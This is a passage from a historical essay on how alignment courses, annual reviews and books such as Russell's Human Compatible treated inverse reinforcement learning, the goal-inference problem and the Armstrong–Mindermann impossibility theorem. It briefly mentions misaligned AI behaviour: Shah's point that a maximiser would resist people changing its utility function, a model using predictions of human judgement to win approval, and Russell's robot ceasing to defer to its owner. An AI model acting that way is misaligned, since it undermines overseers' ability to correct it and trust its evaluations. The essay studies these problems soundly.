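In the late-2022 version, Ngo kept behavioural cloning and RLHF but replaced the third technique, IRL, with readings on using language models to help people supervise other models. In one paper, models write critiques that help people notice flaws. In another, a language model automatically looks for inputs that make a model misbehave (red-teaming). Ngo also added InstructGPT to the list. The last core reading was Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, which Ngo expected to take ten minutes and dated to 2015, three years before Shah reposted it.

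Participants therefore had to read an argument that inferring people's goals is hard, but no longer had to read an explanation of the main method for doing so. Christiano outlines the general approach before criticising it, but not in enough detail to show how an IRL algorithm works. Participants who skipped the optional readings would otherwise have learned about IRL mainly from Ngo's sentence about implausibly accurate models.

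The optional readings gave a fuller picture. The CIRL paper (40 minutes) presented a version of the method, Armstrong's essay (15 minutes) gave the strongest statement of the objection, and a 2015 paper by Evans and others (25 minutes) offered a constructive response, about learning the preferences of people with known biases. Reading all three would have added 80 minutes to the two hours that the week's preparation already took, and there were nine other optional readings.

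Ngo's curriculum does not explain why IRL lost its place, but in this syllabus, at least, the change seems to have been made mostly to make room for newer work. Ngo's doubts about CIRL may have contributed, and so may the participants who wanted more current machine learning. But the objection to IRL can't account for the timing by itself, because Christiano's essay was already several years old when Ngo made IRL a core topic in early 2022, and Ngo's note criticised the method even then. More research on language models became available during that year, including the papers on InstructGPT, critiques and red-teaming.

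### What Ngo used the essay for

Ngo used Christiano's essay to explain why the following weeks of the course covered extensions of the techniques participants had just studied. He told them that inferring human values is probably too hard for those techniques to do reliably. The extensions are forms of scalable oversight, which are ways for people to supervise an AI on tasks they can't easily judge unaided. For example, a model can summarise a book by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries, so that people can check its work without reading the whole book. In iterated amplification, people use a weak AI to help train a slightly stronger one, then use that one to train the next. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who won.

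Participants in this version had just studied behavioural cloning and RLHF, so a careful reader would have taken the essay more as an argument that human feedback would not be enough than as an explanation of what went wrong with IRL. The objection supports this reading, since it applies to ratings as much as to any other behaviour.

It is less obvious that the essay supports scalable oversight. Christiano asks for better models of human error, whereas splitting a task into parts is meant to help people make fewer errors. If the commuter can't judge a 30-year transport plan for her city, she might still judge whether one bus route is worth its cost, and whether a list of such judgements adds up to a sensible plan. The machine then depends less on a theory of her errors. Christiano pursued this idea himself, and his 2018 paper on amplification was a core reading in the following week. But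 a small error that she makes about every route would still carry over into the plan, and the essay doesn't show that it would not matter.

Ngo told participants that these methods were less well verified than the previous week's, but that there were stronger reasons to think they might scale up to help align AGI. He added that no known technique had both advantages. The two weeks followed a classification from a talk by Christiano, in which the earlier techniques are ways to "learn from teacher" and the later ones ways to "build a better teacher". An essay about what a learner can't get from an unreliable teacher fits naturally into a course organised this way.

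### The exercises

Each week participants chose one exercise from a short list. Two of this week's five were about the case against value learning. One, for people who knew CIRL, was to consider whether it helps with the problems Christiano describes. The other was to read Armstrong's essay and then answer the question "why does reward learning ever work in practice?"

The second question is a good corrective because answering it shows that the theorem doesn't rule out reward learning. The obvious answer is that researchers add an assumption, such as that people usually choose what they like, and that the assumption is true often enough. A participant who worked this out would have arrived at the condition about additional assumptions in Shah's summary.

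The question about CIRL is harder. A good answer is probably that CIRL gives the machine better evidence, because the person has a reason to teach it, but does not supply the error model.

Few participants may have done the exercise on Armstrong. The organisers' review of the summer 2021 round reported that most people either didn't find the exercises particularly useful or didn't do them, because facilitators rarely brought them up in the discussions. The Armstrong exercise also depended on an optional reading.

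In his descriptions of the optional readings, Ngo gives IRL and training a reward model as two examples of reward learning. He introduces Armstrong's essay by calling people's imperfect rationality a key challenge for reward learning. He says Armstrong argues that accounting for irrationality "will be difficult", and explains that the simplest combination of preferences and biases is not necessarily the most accurate. This is milder than the last sentence of Armstrong's essay and closer to what Armstrong and Mindermann proved. Ngo does not claim anywhere in the week's material that researchers abandoned IRL because of the theorem.

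It is also unclear how many facilitated groups used the late-2022 text. The archived copy is marked obsolete, and the round that began in February 2023 used a newer curriculum. But anyone could read the older one online, and Ngo intended it for independent readers as well as groups. He also compiled a follow-on course, Alignment 201, and planned weeks on decomposing tasks, preventing misgeneralisation, interpretability and several other subjects. He planned none on learning values, so the course did not restore IRL to its earlier place.

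### The essays on goals

In early 2021, Shah's essay *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* was required reading in a different week. It comes from the second part of *Value Learning*, which is about whether an advanced AI has to be a maximiser. The optional readings included another essay from that part, on why coherence arguments such as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem do not imply goal-directed behaviour. With Christiano's essay on ambitious and narrow value learning, the course listed three readings from outside the first part of the sequence. The only reading that made the first part's argument was the *Occam's razor* paper, which is not in the sequence.

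Ngo made Shah's essay on goal-directed agents optional in the early 2022 version. A participant from the first round had mixed feelings about the change. The participant had not found the essay very convincing, but before the course had assumed that any superintelligent AI must pursue a goal, because AI systems are trained with objective functions. Reading Ngo's own chapter on goals and agency had corrected this assumption. Now the week's required readings seemed to take large-scale goals for granted.

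Ngo agreed that the question was important but replied that he was struggling to find a satisfactory reading and was "not totally happy with any of the posts covering this". He soon decided that Joe Carlsmith's report *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* handled the question better, and added two of its sections to the core list. His stated reason was the quality of the available writing, and he did not say that Shah's conclusions were wrong. By late 2022 he had moved Carlsmith's report to the further readings, and Shah's essay was no longer in that week's list.

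The week on learning from humans also no longer included the essay on ambitious and narrow value learning. A participant in late 2022 therefore read about how hard it is to infer values, but read neither that essay nor Shah's, which both explain when a machine would need to infer all of those values.

### The essay beside its method in 2023

BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*, which credits Ngo with the original design, had ten units, but none was devoted to learning from humans. That material moved to the unit on reward misspecification and instrumental convergence. Reward misspecification is when the reward a designer writes down fails to capture what the designer wants. Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different goals give an AI reason to acquire power and resources.

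BlueDot Impact's *Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence* lists eight main resources, totaling 80 minutes. The last two are an example of IRL and Christiano's essay on goal inference. Steinhardt and Evans's essay on misspecification and IRL is listed as an optional resource, its first appearance in any surviving version. A facilitator's reading list, *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, also has the IRL example and Christiano's goal inference essay as main readings, and describes the example as a video from 2016. The facilitator's list includes a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* where BlueDot's has an essay by Christiano on how AI might cause a catastrophe, so BlueDot may have adjusted the unit during the year.

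So participants in 2023 learned something about the method before reading the objection to it. Of the surviving versions, only the late 2022 version assigned the objection alone.

But the new order may have made the essay look more like a verdict on IRL. In 2022 the essay came after RLHF and just before scalable oversight, which Ngo had said it was there to motivate. In 2023 it came straight after the example of IRL, and a unit on another subject separated it from the unit on splitting up tasks. Someone who watched a video about IRL and then read an essay on why goal inference is hard could easily conclude that this difficulty was why researchers no longer used IRL, even if the course never said so.

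*AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, whose author had been a participant in 2021 and then a paid facilitator, presents RLHF and IRL as two ways for an AI to learn from people when nobody can write down the right reward. It describes IRL as learning a reward function "purely from observations" and doesn't mention Christiano's objection that observations are not enough. One person's notes are weak evidence about everyone else, but they show that someone could lead discussions on this reading and leave its main argument out of a summary of the week.

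The main readings in 2023 still included later work by Shah. The next unit assigned a 2022 article by Shah and others on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system trained with a correct specification still learns the wrong goal. The course had always separated this problem from choosing the right objective. Even a complete solution to Christiano's problem would leave goal misgeneralisation unsolved, which gave course designers another reason not to spend much of a short course on how to infer a reward function.

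### From 2024 onwards

BlueDot Impact redesigned the course in 2024. Its *Template Session Plan*, which facilitators used in March of that year, has units on what AI safety is, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, scalable oversight, interpretability and technical governance. None of them is about inferring values from behaviour. In the session on AI safety, participants sort real cases of misbehaving systems into outer and inner alignment failures. They also vote instinctively on six statements, then discuss their disagreements in pairs. One statement, that we must "solve" moral philosophy to align AI with human values, is the closest that session's plan comes to the question behind ambitious value learning.

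Christiano's essay became optional in the redesigned course. BlueDot Impact's unit *What is AI alignment?* has seven main resources, which take 2 hours and 10 minutes and are mostly general introductions to the field and its risks. The essay is one of 20 optional resources, which also include pieces on digital minds and a video of AI agents playing hide and seek. The unit has no reading on IRL, and nothing else in it leads up to the essay, so a participant who opened the essay probably did so out of personal interest.

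The 2023 version is therefore the last one known to have assigned the essay to everyone. The essay had been a core reading for at most about two years by then, since the introduction to the early-2022 week doesn't mention it. No surviving list includes any of the other five essays in the first part of *Value Learning* as a core or main reading. Armstrong's argument was optional reading in early 2021, as a paper, and in late 2022, as an essay.

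No single reading replaced Christiano's essay. Ngo's course had used it partly to persuade people that RLHF would not be enough, and by 2024 the course had a unit on RLHF followed directly by one on scalable oversight. In those units, a teacher could make the same point using problems people had already seen in chatbots, such as agreeing with whatever the user says, without starting from an imaginary machine with unlimited data about one person.

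BlueDot Impact then replaced the alignment course. In its *course portfolio vision*, it announced a new set of courses, starting in late 2025 and based on "defence-in-depth", which means relying on several layers of protection in case one fails. It said that OpenAI's o3 model had shown that the pace of AI progress had shifted, and that it had interviewed more than 50 experts about what people now needed to learn. These reasons concerned how fast AI was changing rather than whether a machine can infer values.

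According to *Technical AI Safety*, a participant's summary of the six-week course BlueDot ran in 2025, the part on training safer models covered filtering training data, RLHF, and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from another model's feedback, based on written principles. Participants also studied the limits of such methods, including Anthropic's research on how a small amount of poisoned data can affect a model of any size. In Constitutional AI, people write the principles down, so the question of how to infer them from behaviour hardly comes up.

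According to Landes's *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, by February 2026 BlueDot was running four courses, on AGI strategy, technical AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. The alignment course was no longer among them. The outline in BlueDot Impact's *The technical challenge with AI* includes a 70-minute unit called "Teaching AI right from wrong". Most of the rest is about testing models for dangerous abilities, understanding what happens inside them, and limiting the harm if something goes wrong.

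### The AI Safety Atlas

People also entered the field through MATS and ARENA, which train people for alignment research using their own curricula. The BlueDot lists don't show what those curricula contain. The AI Safety Atlas, a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, included IRL even after BlueDot had dropped it. Its chapter on reward misspecification covers IRL, imitation learning and behavioural cloning, and examines the limitations of each as a way to stop machines from exploiting flawed rewards. The chapter then covers learning from feedback, including RLHF and Constitutional AI.

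In CeSIA's Atlas, the chapter *Learning from feedback* still teaches IRL, but then turns to human feedback because some behaviour is so intricate that learning from demonstrations becomes "untenable". Christiano and colleagues gave much the same reason in 2017 for using feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

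## What annual reviews and field overviews said

People who never joined a course could learn about alignment from annual reviews and overviews, some of which condensed hundreds of articles into a few pages. These usually covered Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in a sentence or two. To summarise it accurately, a writer has to state that behaviour does not reveal values unless the machine assumes something about how people err. The writer also has to avoid overstating the result about simplicity, since Armstrong and Mindermann proved only that certain absurd explanations are almost as simple as the simplest one. Writers often left out one of these qualifications, and sometimes the same writer restored it later.

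### A review from before the essays

The theorem appeared in a survey of the field, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), five months before *Value Learning* began. The review presents inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a way for designers to leave some of the work of writing a reward function to machine learning. Its example of successful IRL is a program that learned acrobatic helicopter flight by observing a human pilot and eventually flew better than the pilot.

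A machine can improve on its teacher in this way if the teacher's errors are random. If a pilot tries to hover at ten metres and misses by up to a metre in either direction, the average height over many flights will be close to ten. But if the pilot always hovers a metre too low, the average will be nine, and a machine that assumes random errors will aim for nine.

Everitt and colleagues had two reservations about IRL. First, training data collected before a machine starts work may not cover the situations it meets later, so they thought it might be better for the machine to keep learning from people as it works, as in an assistance game. Second, people have systematic biases, so a naive use of IRL or assistance games could infer the wrong reward function. They cited a method that Evans and others had developed to handle some human-like irrationalities, then stated in one sentence the theorem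 that nothing can be learned about the reward function without assumptions about the type of irrationality.

That summary is accurate, and its placement helps because a reader who has just learned of a method that makes such assumptions is unlikely to take the theorem as proof that IRL can't work. Everitt and colleagues don't discuss simplicity.

Everitt and colleagues then compare IRL with learning from people's stated preferences, and consider the two fundamentally similar. Someone who chooses one action over another can be read as preferring the future that follows from it. But they think that learning from preferences "seems to require weaker rationality assumptions", since it may be easier to state a preference correctly than to act on it. They tentatively made this modest argument for human feedback nearly four years before InstructGPT, and Steinhardt and Evans's warnings also support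 it.

Their review also includes a proposal for where the missing assumptions might come from. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay had suggested that human values depend largely on brain circuits that all mammals share. A machine could start with those mammalian values and learn the details from a person's behaviour. If it assumed that the commuter avoids pain and cares about her children, for instance, it could reject the theory that she wants the opposite of everything she pursues. Sarma and others proposed first checking the relevant neuroscience results.

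### Four summaries in one month

In December 2018, a month after Shah finished posting the first part of *Value Learning*, an annual review that compares AI safety organisations for donors covered both the theorem and the essays. The reviewer thought the theorem's basic point was trivial, because anyone free to invent irrationalities can make any values fit any action, but admitted to not having realised how much trouble this causes for IRL and called the paper excellent.

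The reviewer considered the result about simplicity more important, and told donors that the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour would almost certainly be a degenerate one. This claim is stronger than anything Armstrong and Mindermann proved, and a donor who read only the review would have thought they had proved Occam's razor useless for explaining behaviour.

The reviewer was more careful about the need for assumptions, describing people who may be irrational "in unknown ways" and concluding that programmers would have to build in some prior beliefs about human values. One candidate was the belief that people usually tell the truth, but the reviewer noted that speaking is also an action, so interpreting it raises the same difficulty. Prior beliefs could also come from psychology and evolutionary biology.

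The reviewer still supported research on IRL. They welcomed the work by Reddy and colleagues as a way to avoid the theorem, because people's goals might be better understood in some areas of life than others. They also recommended more work like a project that applied IRL to an Atari game, since success at video games could persuade other researchers that safer methods need not perform much worse. The reviewer called *Value Learning* a nice introduction but said most of it was not very new, which is fair because the first part of the collection consisted mostly of reposts.

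In *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, a survey finished in the same month, Micah Carroll (2018) compares alignment methods by the signal they learn from, what they assume about people, what they produce and how well they scale. Carroll also explains how to describe all of them as versions of the assistance game, or CIRL, which lets readers directly compare the assumptions each method makes about people. The theorem would then be a reason to examine those assumptions, including the ones behind human feedback.

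That December, Shah explained the theorem in an interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, saying that a machine can learn nothing about a person's reward function from behaviour "without making any more assumptions". Shah described the research on learning biases as a search for weaker assumptions that would still be enough. A week later, Shah summarised the interview for a weekly newsletter on alignment research. One highlight was that anyone who wants to infer a utility function by IRL and then optimise it must account for systematic biases, which is hard and subject to an impossibility result.

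The newsletter therefore left out the condition about assumptions, and Shah told readers that the highlights omitted their supporting arguments. But it kept another restriction by applying the difficulty only to inferring a utility function that a machine then optimises. It raised no objection to using IRL for a route planner. The next highlight was that people are good at inferring each other's goals, and that IRL could reasonably be expected to copy this ability.

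### Shah's other reason for doubt

Shah was less worried about the theorem than the newsletter's first highlight might suggest. In the interview, Shah said that people work out what others want all the time, so they must be using some fairly simple assumptions. They might assume, for example, that others choose close to the best option when the consequences are obvious, and do so less reliably as a task gets harder.

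These assumptions would help with the commuter. If two websites sell the same train ticket and she buys the one that is £2 cheaper, a machine that assumes her obvious choices reflect what she wants can infer that she would rather keep her money. It can then use prices to interpret her harder choices. The machine needed this kind of starting point to tell whether someone who buys less cake at a higher price is acting sensibly.

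Shah suggested that people manage this by using themselves as a model of how others think. They don't need to share the other person's values. Shah doesn't value hip-hop dancing, but can tell that someone who does a lot of it probably enjoys it. The method works less well between cultures. Shah, who had lived in India and the United States, thought Americans often struggled to understand how Indians see family expectations.

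The experiments on learning biases had left Shah with a mixed but mostly negative view of the approach. They did not show that it would never work, and Shah thought IRL programs might one day infer goals as well as people do. Even then, Shah would not have wanted a machine to optimise the inferred goals into the far future.

One of Shah's examples is a future in which people can copy themselves as software. Most people now believe that everyone should have an equal vote. But if each copy could vote, someone in a country of 50 million voters could decide every election by making 50 million copies of themselves. Nobody's past behaviour shows what they would want to do about this, because nobody has had to think about it. Even a perfect model of human error would not reveal the answer, because people have not formed one yet.

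The interviewer asked whether a machine could keep updating its reward function as people changed. Shah thought this was broadly reasonable, but noted that a machine trying to maximise its present utility function has a reason to stop people from changing it. It might also begin long-term plans that people later regret and can't undo. Shah considered it settled that no one should infer a utility function by IRL and optimise it forever, but was undecided about compromises such as keeping the machine uncertain.

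Shah thought IRL started from "some fundamentally flawed paradigm", in which people have a fixed set of values to be found. Shah preferred to build systems that do what people want at the moment and change as people change. Christiano and Armstrong questioned ambitious value learning because they doubted that a machine could infer the right utility function, whereas Shah doubted that there was one to infer. Shah's objection would also apply to a complete utility function learned from ratings, but not to using IRL for small tasks, during which people's wishes change little.

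### One review at two lengths

Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* selects from perhaps 500 articles, mostly from 2019, and links to more than 300 of them. The long version is about 8,300 words and the short one about 1,600. Shah tried to make the long version fair to the people whose work it summarises. Shah recommended the short version to people with less time, but warned that it only gives a sense of the topics. Those readers would be the least likely to check it against the original papers.

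| Topic | Long version | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| Separating values from the rest of behaviour | No clear criterion, "although it hasn't been proven that simplicity doesn't work, and human priors help" | "There's no clear way to do this" |
| What follows | Ambitious value learning is hard | People have historically thought that learning all of human value is very hard |
| Wrong models of people | Current algorithms are not robust to them, and in one case a less accurate model was more robust | Value learning seems quite fragile |
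| Uncertainty about the utility function | Works only under several conditions | Works if everything is specified correctly, "a big if" |
| Practical research | A list of recent work, including improvements in IRL | Not included |

The long version is more accurate about simplicity than the donors' review from a year earlier. Shah also restores the condition that the newsletter had left out by remarking that "human priors help," meaning that a machine might separate values from errors if it started with the kind of assumptions people make about each other.

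The short version leaves out both qualifications, although Shah follows the objection there with reasons for optimism. A machine might learn a utility function that is good enough without being perfect, and it might stay uncertain and keep learning from people. These reasons correct the impression that value learning is hopeless, but someone who read only the short version wouldn't learn that the objection depends on what the machine assumes.

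In the long version, Shah also mentions a case in which a simpler, less accurate model of people was more robust to error. This complicates the argument for better models, since supporters of value learning hoped that more accurate psychology would lead to more accurate inferences. Hong and colleagues later proved that a more accurate model gives a tighter guarantee, but only under conditions that may not hold.

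Shah also lists reasons to avoid putting detailed models of people into an AI. A machine that can predict human judgement could use its predictions to win people's agreement, so testing whether it agrees with people would no longer show that it is safe. A machine that represents human suffering might, because of a bug, try to cause it. Armstrong and Mindermann's trick of reversing a reward function's sign shows how small such a bug could be. Very detailed models might also be conscious and able to suffer. If these worries are right, solving Christiano's problem would create new dangers.

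Some people hoped to avoid the problem by building machines that would imitate humans rather than try to surpass them. Shah reports that even this was controversial, because humans may not be safe to imitate, perfect imitation may be too hard, and training a machine to imitate might produce one that pursues a goal of its own.

A single sentence covers another possible solution, that an AI might model the world so well that people could instruct it in ordinary language and it would do what they meant. Barnett later argued with MIRI, partly about what followed once language models came close to this.

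Shah's main concern about good-enough utility functions is that people predict each other's values well only in normal situations, while a powerful AI would probably create extreme ones. Armstrong's agenda for combining partial preferences tries to deal with such cases. One objection was that progress in machine learning has mostly come from using more computing power, whereas Armstrong's plan requires people to solve many hard problems explicitly. In a comment marked as personal opinion, Shah disagreed that researchers had to solve those problems before anyone built powerful AI.

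The long version also explains the conditions behind the short version's "big if". The machine's initial list of possible utility functions has to include the true one, and its model of how people behave has to be correct. For example, suppose the commuter values a minute at 2 pence, but the machine considers only 10 pence and 20 pence as possibilities. Because she usually takes the bus, the machine becomes confident that the answer is 10. It will then pay an extra £1.50 for a taxi that saves her 20 minutes, valuing them at £2 when they are worth only 40 pence to her. The theory also assumes that there is a true utility function and that the person knows it. Shah says that this is not the case, but adds that researchers were working on it.

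In the long version, Shah describes a very large body of practical work on learning from people, including methods that learn about mistakes by comparing better and worse demonstrations, methods that combine several kinds of feedback, and general improvements in imitation learning and IRL. Shah left out many recent papers because there were so many, so readers of this version would not have concluded that the research was shrinking.

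### How the claim became "impossible in theory"

The donors' reviewer returned to the subject at the end of 2019, when describing the maze experiments by Shah, Gundotra and colleagues. The reviewer wrote that learning values and biases together is impossible in theory but possible in practice. This contrast is slightly misleading, because Shah and colleagues had added assumptions that the theorem leaves out. The reviewer made this clear two sentences later, explaining that the method works mainly by assuming that people are close to optimal.

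The reviewer doubted the alternative of learning people's biases from tasks where they are known to act well, because people often seem most irrational about what matters most to them, such as love. If so, biases learned from how the commuter chooses trains might be little help in understanding how she chooses a husband. The maze experiments can't rule this out, since all their simulated people planned the same way across similar tasks.

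By then the reviewer was also using the theorem to judge work it doesn't apply to. One paper proposed to stop machines from doing irreversible damage by having them consider a set of randomly generated goals, since such damage would probably interfere with at least one of those goals. The reviewer could not see how this avoided Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. But the method doesn't infer anyone's values from behaviour, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to fail.

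Even so, assistance games had a prominent place in this review. The reviewer sorted papers under 19 tags, including one for CIRL but none for learning from human feedback. Four of the six works listed for the Center for Human-Compatible AI had the CIRL tag, including Shah's maze experiments.

Shah stated the scope of the theorem most clearly in the 2020 talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, which was based on the literature review. Shah first said that assistance games are exceptionally intractable to compute, then that they need a good model of how people's preferences relate to their behaviour. Shah mentioned the theorem after these two difficulties, as a result about "the super-general case". Shah said that researchers need to solve only the real-world case, which is "merely very, very difficult".

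The talk also used "value learning" more broadly than the essays had. Shah said that a robot that reliably learned to clean a room would count as an example, and suggested that "specification learning" might be a better name. The broader usage is sensible, but it makes the older claim that value learning is close to impossible easier to misread. That claim is about learning everything a person values, and someone who applied it to cleaning a room could reasonably wonder how any robot learns what people want.

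Shah also argued that a machine that learns from demonstrations won't do a task better than the people who demonstrate it, and that one that learns from ratings won't find good behaviour that the raters fail to recognise. Shah's example was a famous move that the program AlphaGo made in the match where it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. No person would have chosen the move, and experts might well have rated it poorly. AlphaGo could find it because its reward depended only on winning.

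Shah overstated the claim about demonstrations, since the helicopter program flew better than its teacher. A machine can average out a pilot's random errors, but the demonstrations won't include a strategy that no pilot has tried. Shah used this difficulty to introduce iterated amplification and debate, and Ngo later used Christiano's essay for much the same purpose. A listener would have learned why both IRL and RLHF might not be enough on their own, but would not have heard that one had replaced the other.

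The table compares how these writers described the difficulty and what they thought of IRL or assistance games.

| Summary | How its writer qualified the difficulty | View of IRL or assistance games |
|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues, May 2018 | It holds without assumptions about the type of irrationality | Promising, especially when the machine keeps learning |
| Donors' review, December 2018 | Programmers need to add prior beliefs, because simplicity won't be enough | Worth pursuing |
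| Shah's interview, December 2018 | It holds without further assumptions | Doubtful as a source of a permanent utility function |
| Shah's newsletter, December 2018 | It concerns a utility function that a machine then optimises | Promising if updated continuously, but nobody knows how |
| Donors' review, 2019 | Impossible in theory, possible in practice | An active area with its own tag |
| Shah's review, long version | Nobody has proved that simplicity fails, and human priors help | An active area with unsolved problems |
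| Shah's review, short version | None, but reasons for optimism follow | Uncertainty and interaction are reasons for hope |
| Shah's talk, 2020 | It concerns only the super-general case | Very hard to compute, and needs a good model of people |

None of these passages describes researchers giving up on IRL or explains why they did. Shah comes closest in the interview, when he describes his own loss of optimism, but that had more to do with optimising a fixed utility function than with the theorem.

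### Overviews organised by problem and agenda

Some overviews divided the field in ways that made the argument about values and errors less central. In October 2019 Christiano posted a talk, *AI alignment landscape*, built around a diagram of what it would take for AI to go well. Its main branches are alignment (getting a system to try to do what people want), competence (the system doing it well) and coping with AI's effects on the world.

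In a comment, Shah agreed that the main technical problem for long-term safety was to give powerful systems the right motivation. Shah hoped that such systems would check with people before taking unusual, irreversible actions. A system that checks first doesn't need a complete account of anyone's values. Since a system with the right motivation can learn what people want as it goes along, someone who accepts this way of dividing the problem could lose interest in ambitious value learning without believing any theorem about it.

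Assistance games still appeared in an overview of the field that Neel Nanda began in 2021 as a final project for the first round of Ngo's course. The longer draft, *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, lists three agendas for building safe AGI: iterated amplification, debate, and making AI "human-compatible", a phrase Russell used as a book title. The course had assigned everyone a summary of the Berkeley centre's agenda that spring, so Nanda's selection matches what participants had read. Nanda later wrote that the full overview would probably never be finished, but a subsequent guide to alignment research took its division of the field from the shorter version.

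The idea of an uncertain machine also persisted after it was no longer tied to IRL. In a discussion of another overview, its author explained that a system could keep track of all the goals that fit its training data, detect when they conflict in a new situation, and let a person decide. Suppose every train the commuter chose was both faster and quieter than the alternative. A machine trained on her choices can't tell whether she cares about speed or quiet, and the difference doesn't matter until a fast, noisy express is added to the timetable. If the machine has kept track of both possibilities, it can ask her before it buys the ticket.

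## What popular books told their readers

Two widely read books presented learning from people's behaviour as one of the best hopes for safe AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell based a plan for redesigning the whole field on this approach, and the science writer Brian Christian told its history in *The Alignment Problem* (2020). The philosopher Toby Ord was more doubtful in *The Precipice* (2020). Yudkowsky and Soares were far gloomier in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but mostly about a different problem.

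### Russell's three principles

Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He proposes three principles instead, as guidance for researchers:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

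Russell uses "preferences" to mean everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. He asks readers to imagine watching two films, each showing a whole life they might lead, and saying which life they would choose. This definition is as broad as the target of ambitious value learning, but Russell does not want a machine to treat any list of preferences as final.

Russell defends the third principle partly by arguing that a preference that could never affect any real or hypothetical choice probably doesn't exist. That is reasonable, but as the cake example showed, it doesn't follow that choices reveal preferences.

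Russell also thinks the evidence is plentiful. Most books, films and broadcasts are about people doing things and other people being upset about it. Even an alien visiting empty houses could infer from the carpets that people like soft, warm floors, and from vases in the middle of tables that people don't want them to fall. He warns that machines should not take everything people write at face value, because people lie and are sometimes wrong about themselves.

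A machine also would not have to copy the behaviour it learned from. If it saw an official taking bribes to pay for his children's education, it should learn that he wants them educated and look for a harmless way to help. This interpretation is sensible, but it already assumes that the bribes are a means and the education is an end.

### The off switch and the fallible owner

Russell explains the value of uncertainty with a game about an off switch. Robbie, a robot, is considering an expensive hotel for its owner, Harriet. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely, so the average is +10. Robbie can book the hotel, drop the idea, or explain the plan and let her switch it off. If she stops the plan exactly when the hotel would be bad for her, which has a probability of 40 per cent, asking her is worth

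0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18

Robbie therefore does better by letting her decide.

This calculation assumes that Harriet decides correctly. Russell says that Robbie should defer less to someone who often acts against her own interests, and gives the example of a self-driving car that should not let a two-year-old switch it off on the freeway. His numbers can be used to work out when Robbie should stop deferring to Harriet. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the hotel is like. The bad hotels she approves have an average value of −20, so asking her is worth 18(1 − e) − 8e, or 18 − 26e. When e is above about 0.31, this is less than 10, the value of booking without asking, so Robbie should book without asking.

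Robbie needs to estimate how often Harriet is wrong before it can tell whether to obey her. It can't do this from her decisions alone, according to the impossibility theorem. The off-switch argument therefore depends on an assumption about human competence, much as ordinary IRL does.

Russell is open about what happens when a robot's starting beliefs exclude the truth. Suppose Harriet values a paperclip at 12 cents and a staple at 88, but Robbie is certain that she values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents and that the two values add up to a dollar. Robbie offers her four paperclips for one staple, and she refuses. The trade would benefit her at every value Robbie considers possible, so it has to treat the refusal as a mistake. That mistake would cost her 25 cents if paperclips were worth 25 cents to her, and 50 cents if they were worth 30. Since Robbie assumes that small mistakes are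 more common than large ones, repeated refusals make Robbie certain that she values a paperclip at 25 cents. Robbie has also mistaken her good judgement for error, which in the hotel game would be a reason to stop asking her.

Russell advises never ruling out a possible preference in advance, including preferences about things nobody thought to list. A robot that knows Harriet cares about sea levels and rainfall, but has never considered the colour of the sky, might turn the sky orange to improve the climate. Russell suggests that a robot could look for preferences it had missed whenever her choices made no sense, but he knew of no working example.

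### Does Russell answer the impossibility argument?

Russell compares the assumption that people are rational to an engineer's assumption that a beam is perfectly rigid, and says the assumption about people is probably much worse. He estimates that a person makes about twenty trillion choices about muscle movements in a lifetime, far too many for anyone to choose the best of all possible lives. Even a computer running for a year at the limits of physics could list all the possible sequences of English words only up to a length of eleven.

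Russell's main example of irrationality is Lee Sedol, who played at least one move against AlphaGo that guaranteed he would lose. A machine should infer that he wanted to win but couldn't calculate far enough ahead, not that he wanted to lose. To infer this, it needs some knowledge of how he thinks.

| Difficulty | Russell's example | What the machine should do |
|---|---|---|
| People act within plans and don't consider most alternatives | While typing a sentence, Russell never wonders whether to take an online rap course instead | Work out which task the person is busy with and how it serves deeper aims |
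| Emotions affect actions | Harriet slaps a stubborn ten-year-old | Attribute the slap to anger and poor self-control, usually not to cruelty |
| Emotions also reveal preferences | Harriet gets angry when little Alice won't do her homework | Learn that she wants Alice to do well at school |
| People misjudge their own tastes | Harriet avoids durian, a strong-smelling fruit, but would love it | Tactfully tell her that she may be wrong |

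The Lee Sedol example contains the main point of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Russell does not cite the theorem in his notes to the chapters that set out the proposal, although the book's notes mention Armstrong on other subjects. He presents the difficulty as a very serious research problem for AI, psychology and neuroscience, but does not tell readers that more observation alone could never solve it.

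Russell replies that people already infer each other's values, with some guidance from biology, "so it seems possible". Like Shah in the 2018 podcast interview, he thinks people do this by using their own minds as a model. Machines can't do this, and he doubts they will soon have a complete model of human thought. He therefore recommends studying the main ways people depart from rationality, and learning preferences from behaviour that includes those departures.

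This reply is compatible with the theorem, because biology would supply some of the missing assumptions. But it doesn't show that researchers could write those assumptions down, or that the assumptions would still work for a machine making unusual decisions on a large scale.

Russell discusses an experiment that shows how hard it can be to agree on what counts as an error. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had people put a hand in cold water for 60 seconds, and on another occasion for the same 60 seconds plus 30 more in water one degree warmer. Most preferred to repeat the longer version, although it contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. Kahneman suggested that their memories had misled them. Russell replies that people need not value an experience by adding up its moments. Even a machine with a perfect record of the choice would need to assume one of these views to infer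 what people value.

### Preferences that change

Russell wants machines to follow the current preferences of living people, and to adapt as those preferences change. But a person's preferences may differ before and after a decision. For example, people often change their views about medical treatment dramatically once they become seriously ill, and it isn't clear which views a machine should respect.

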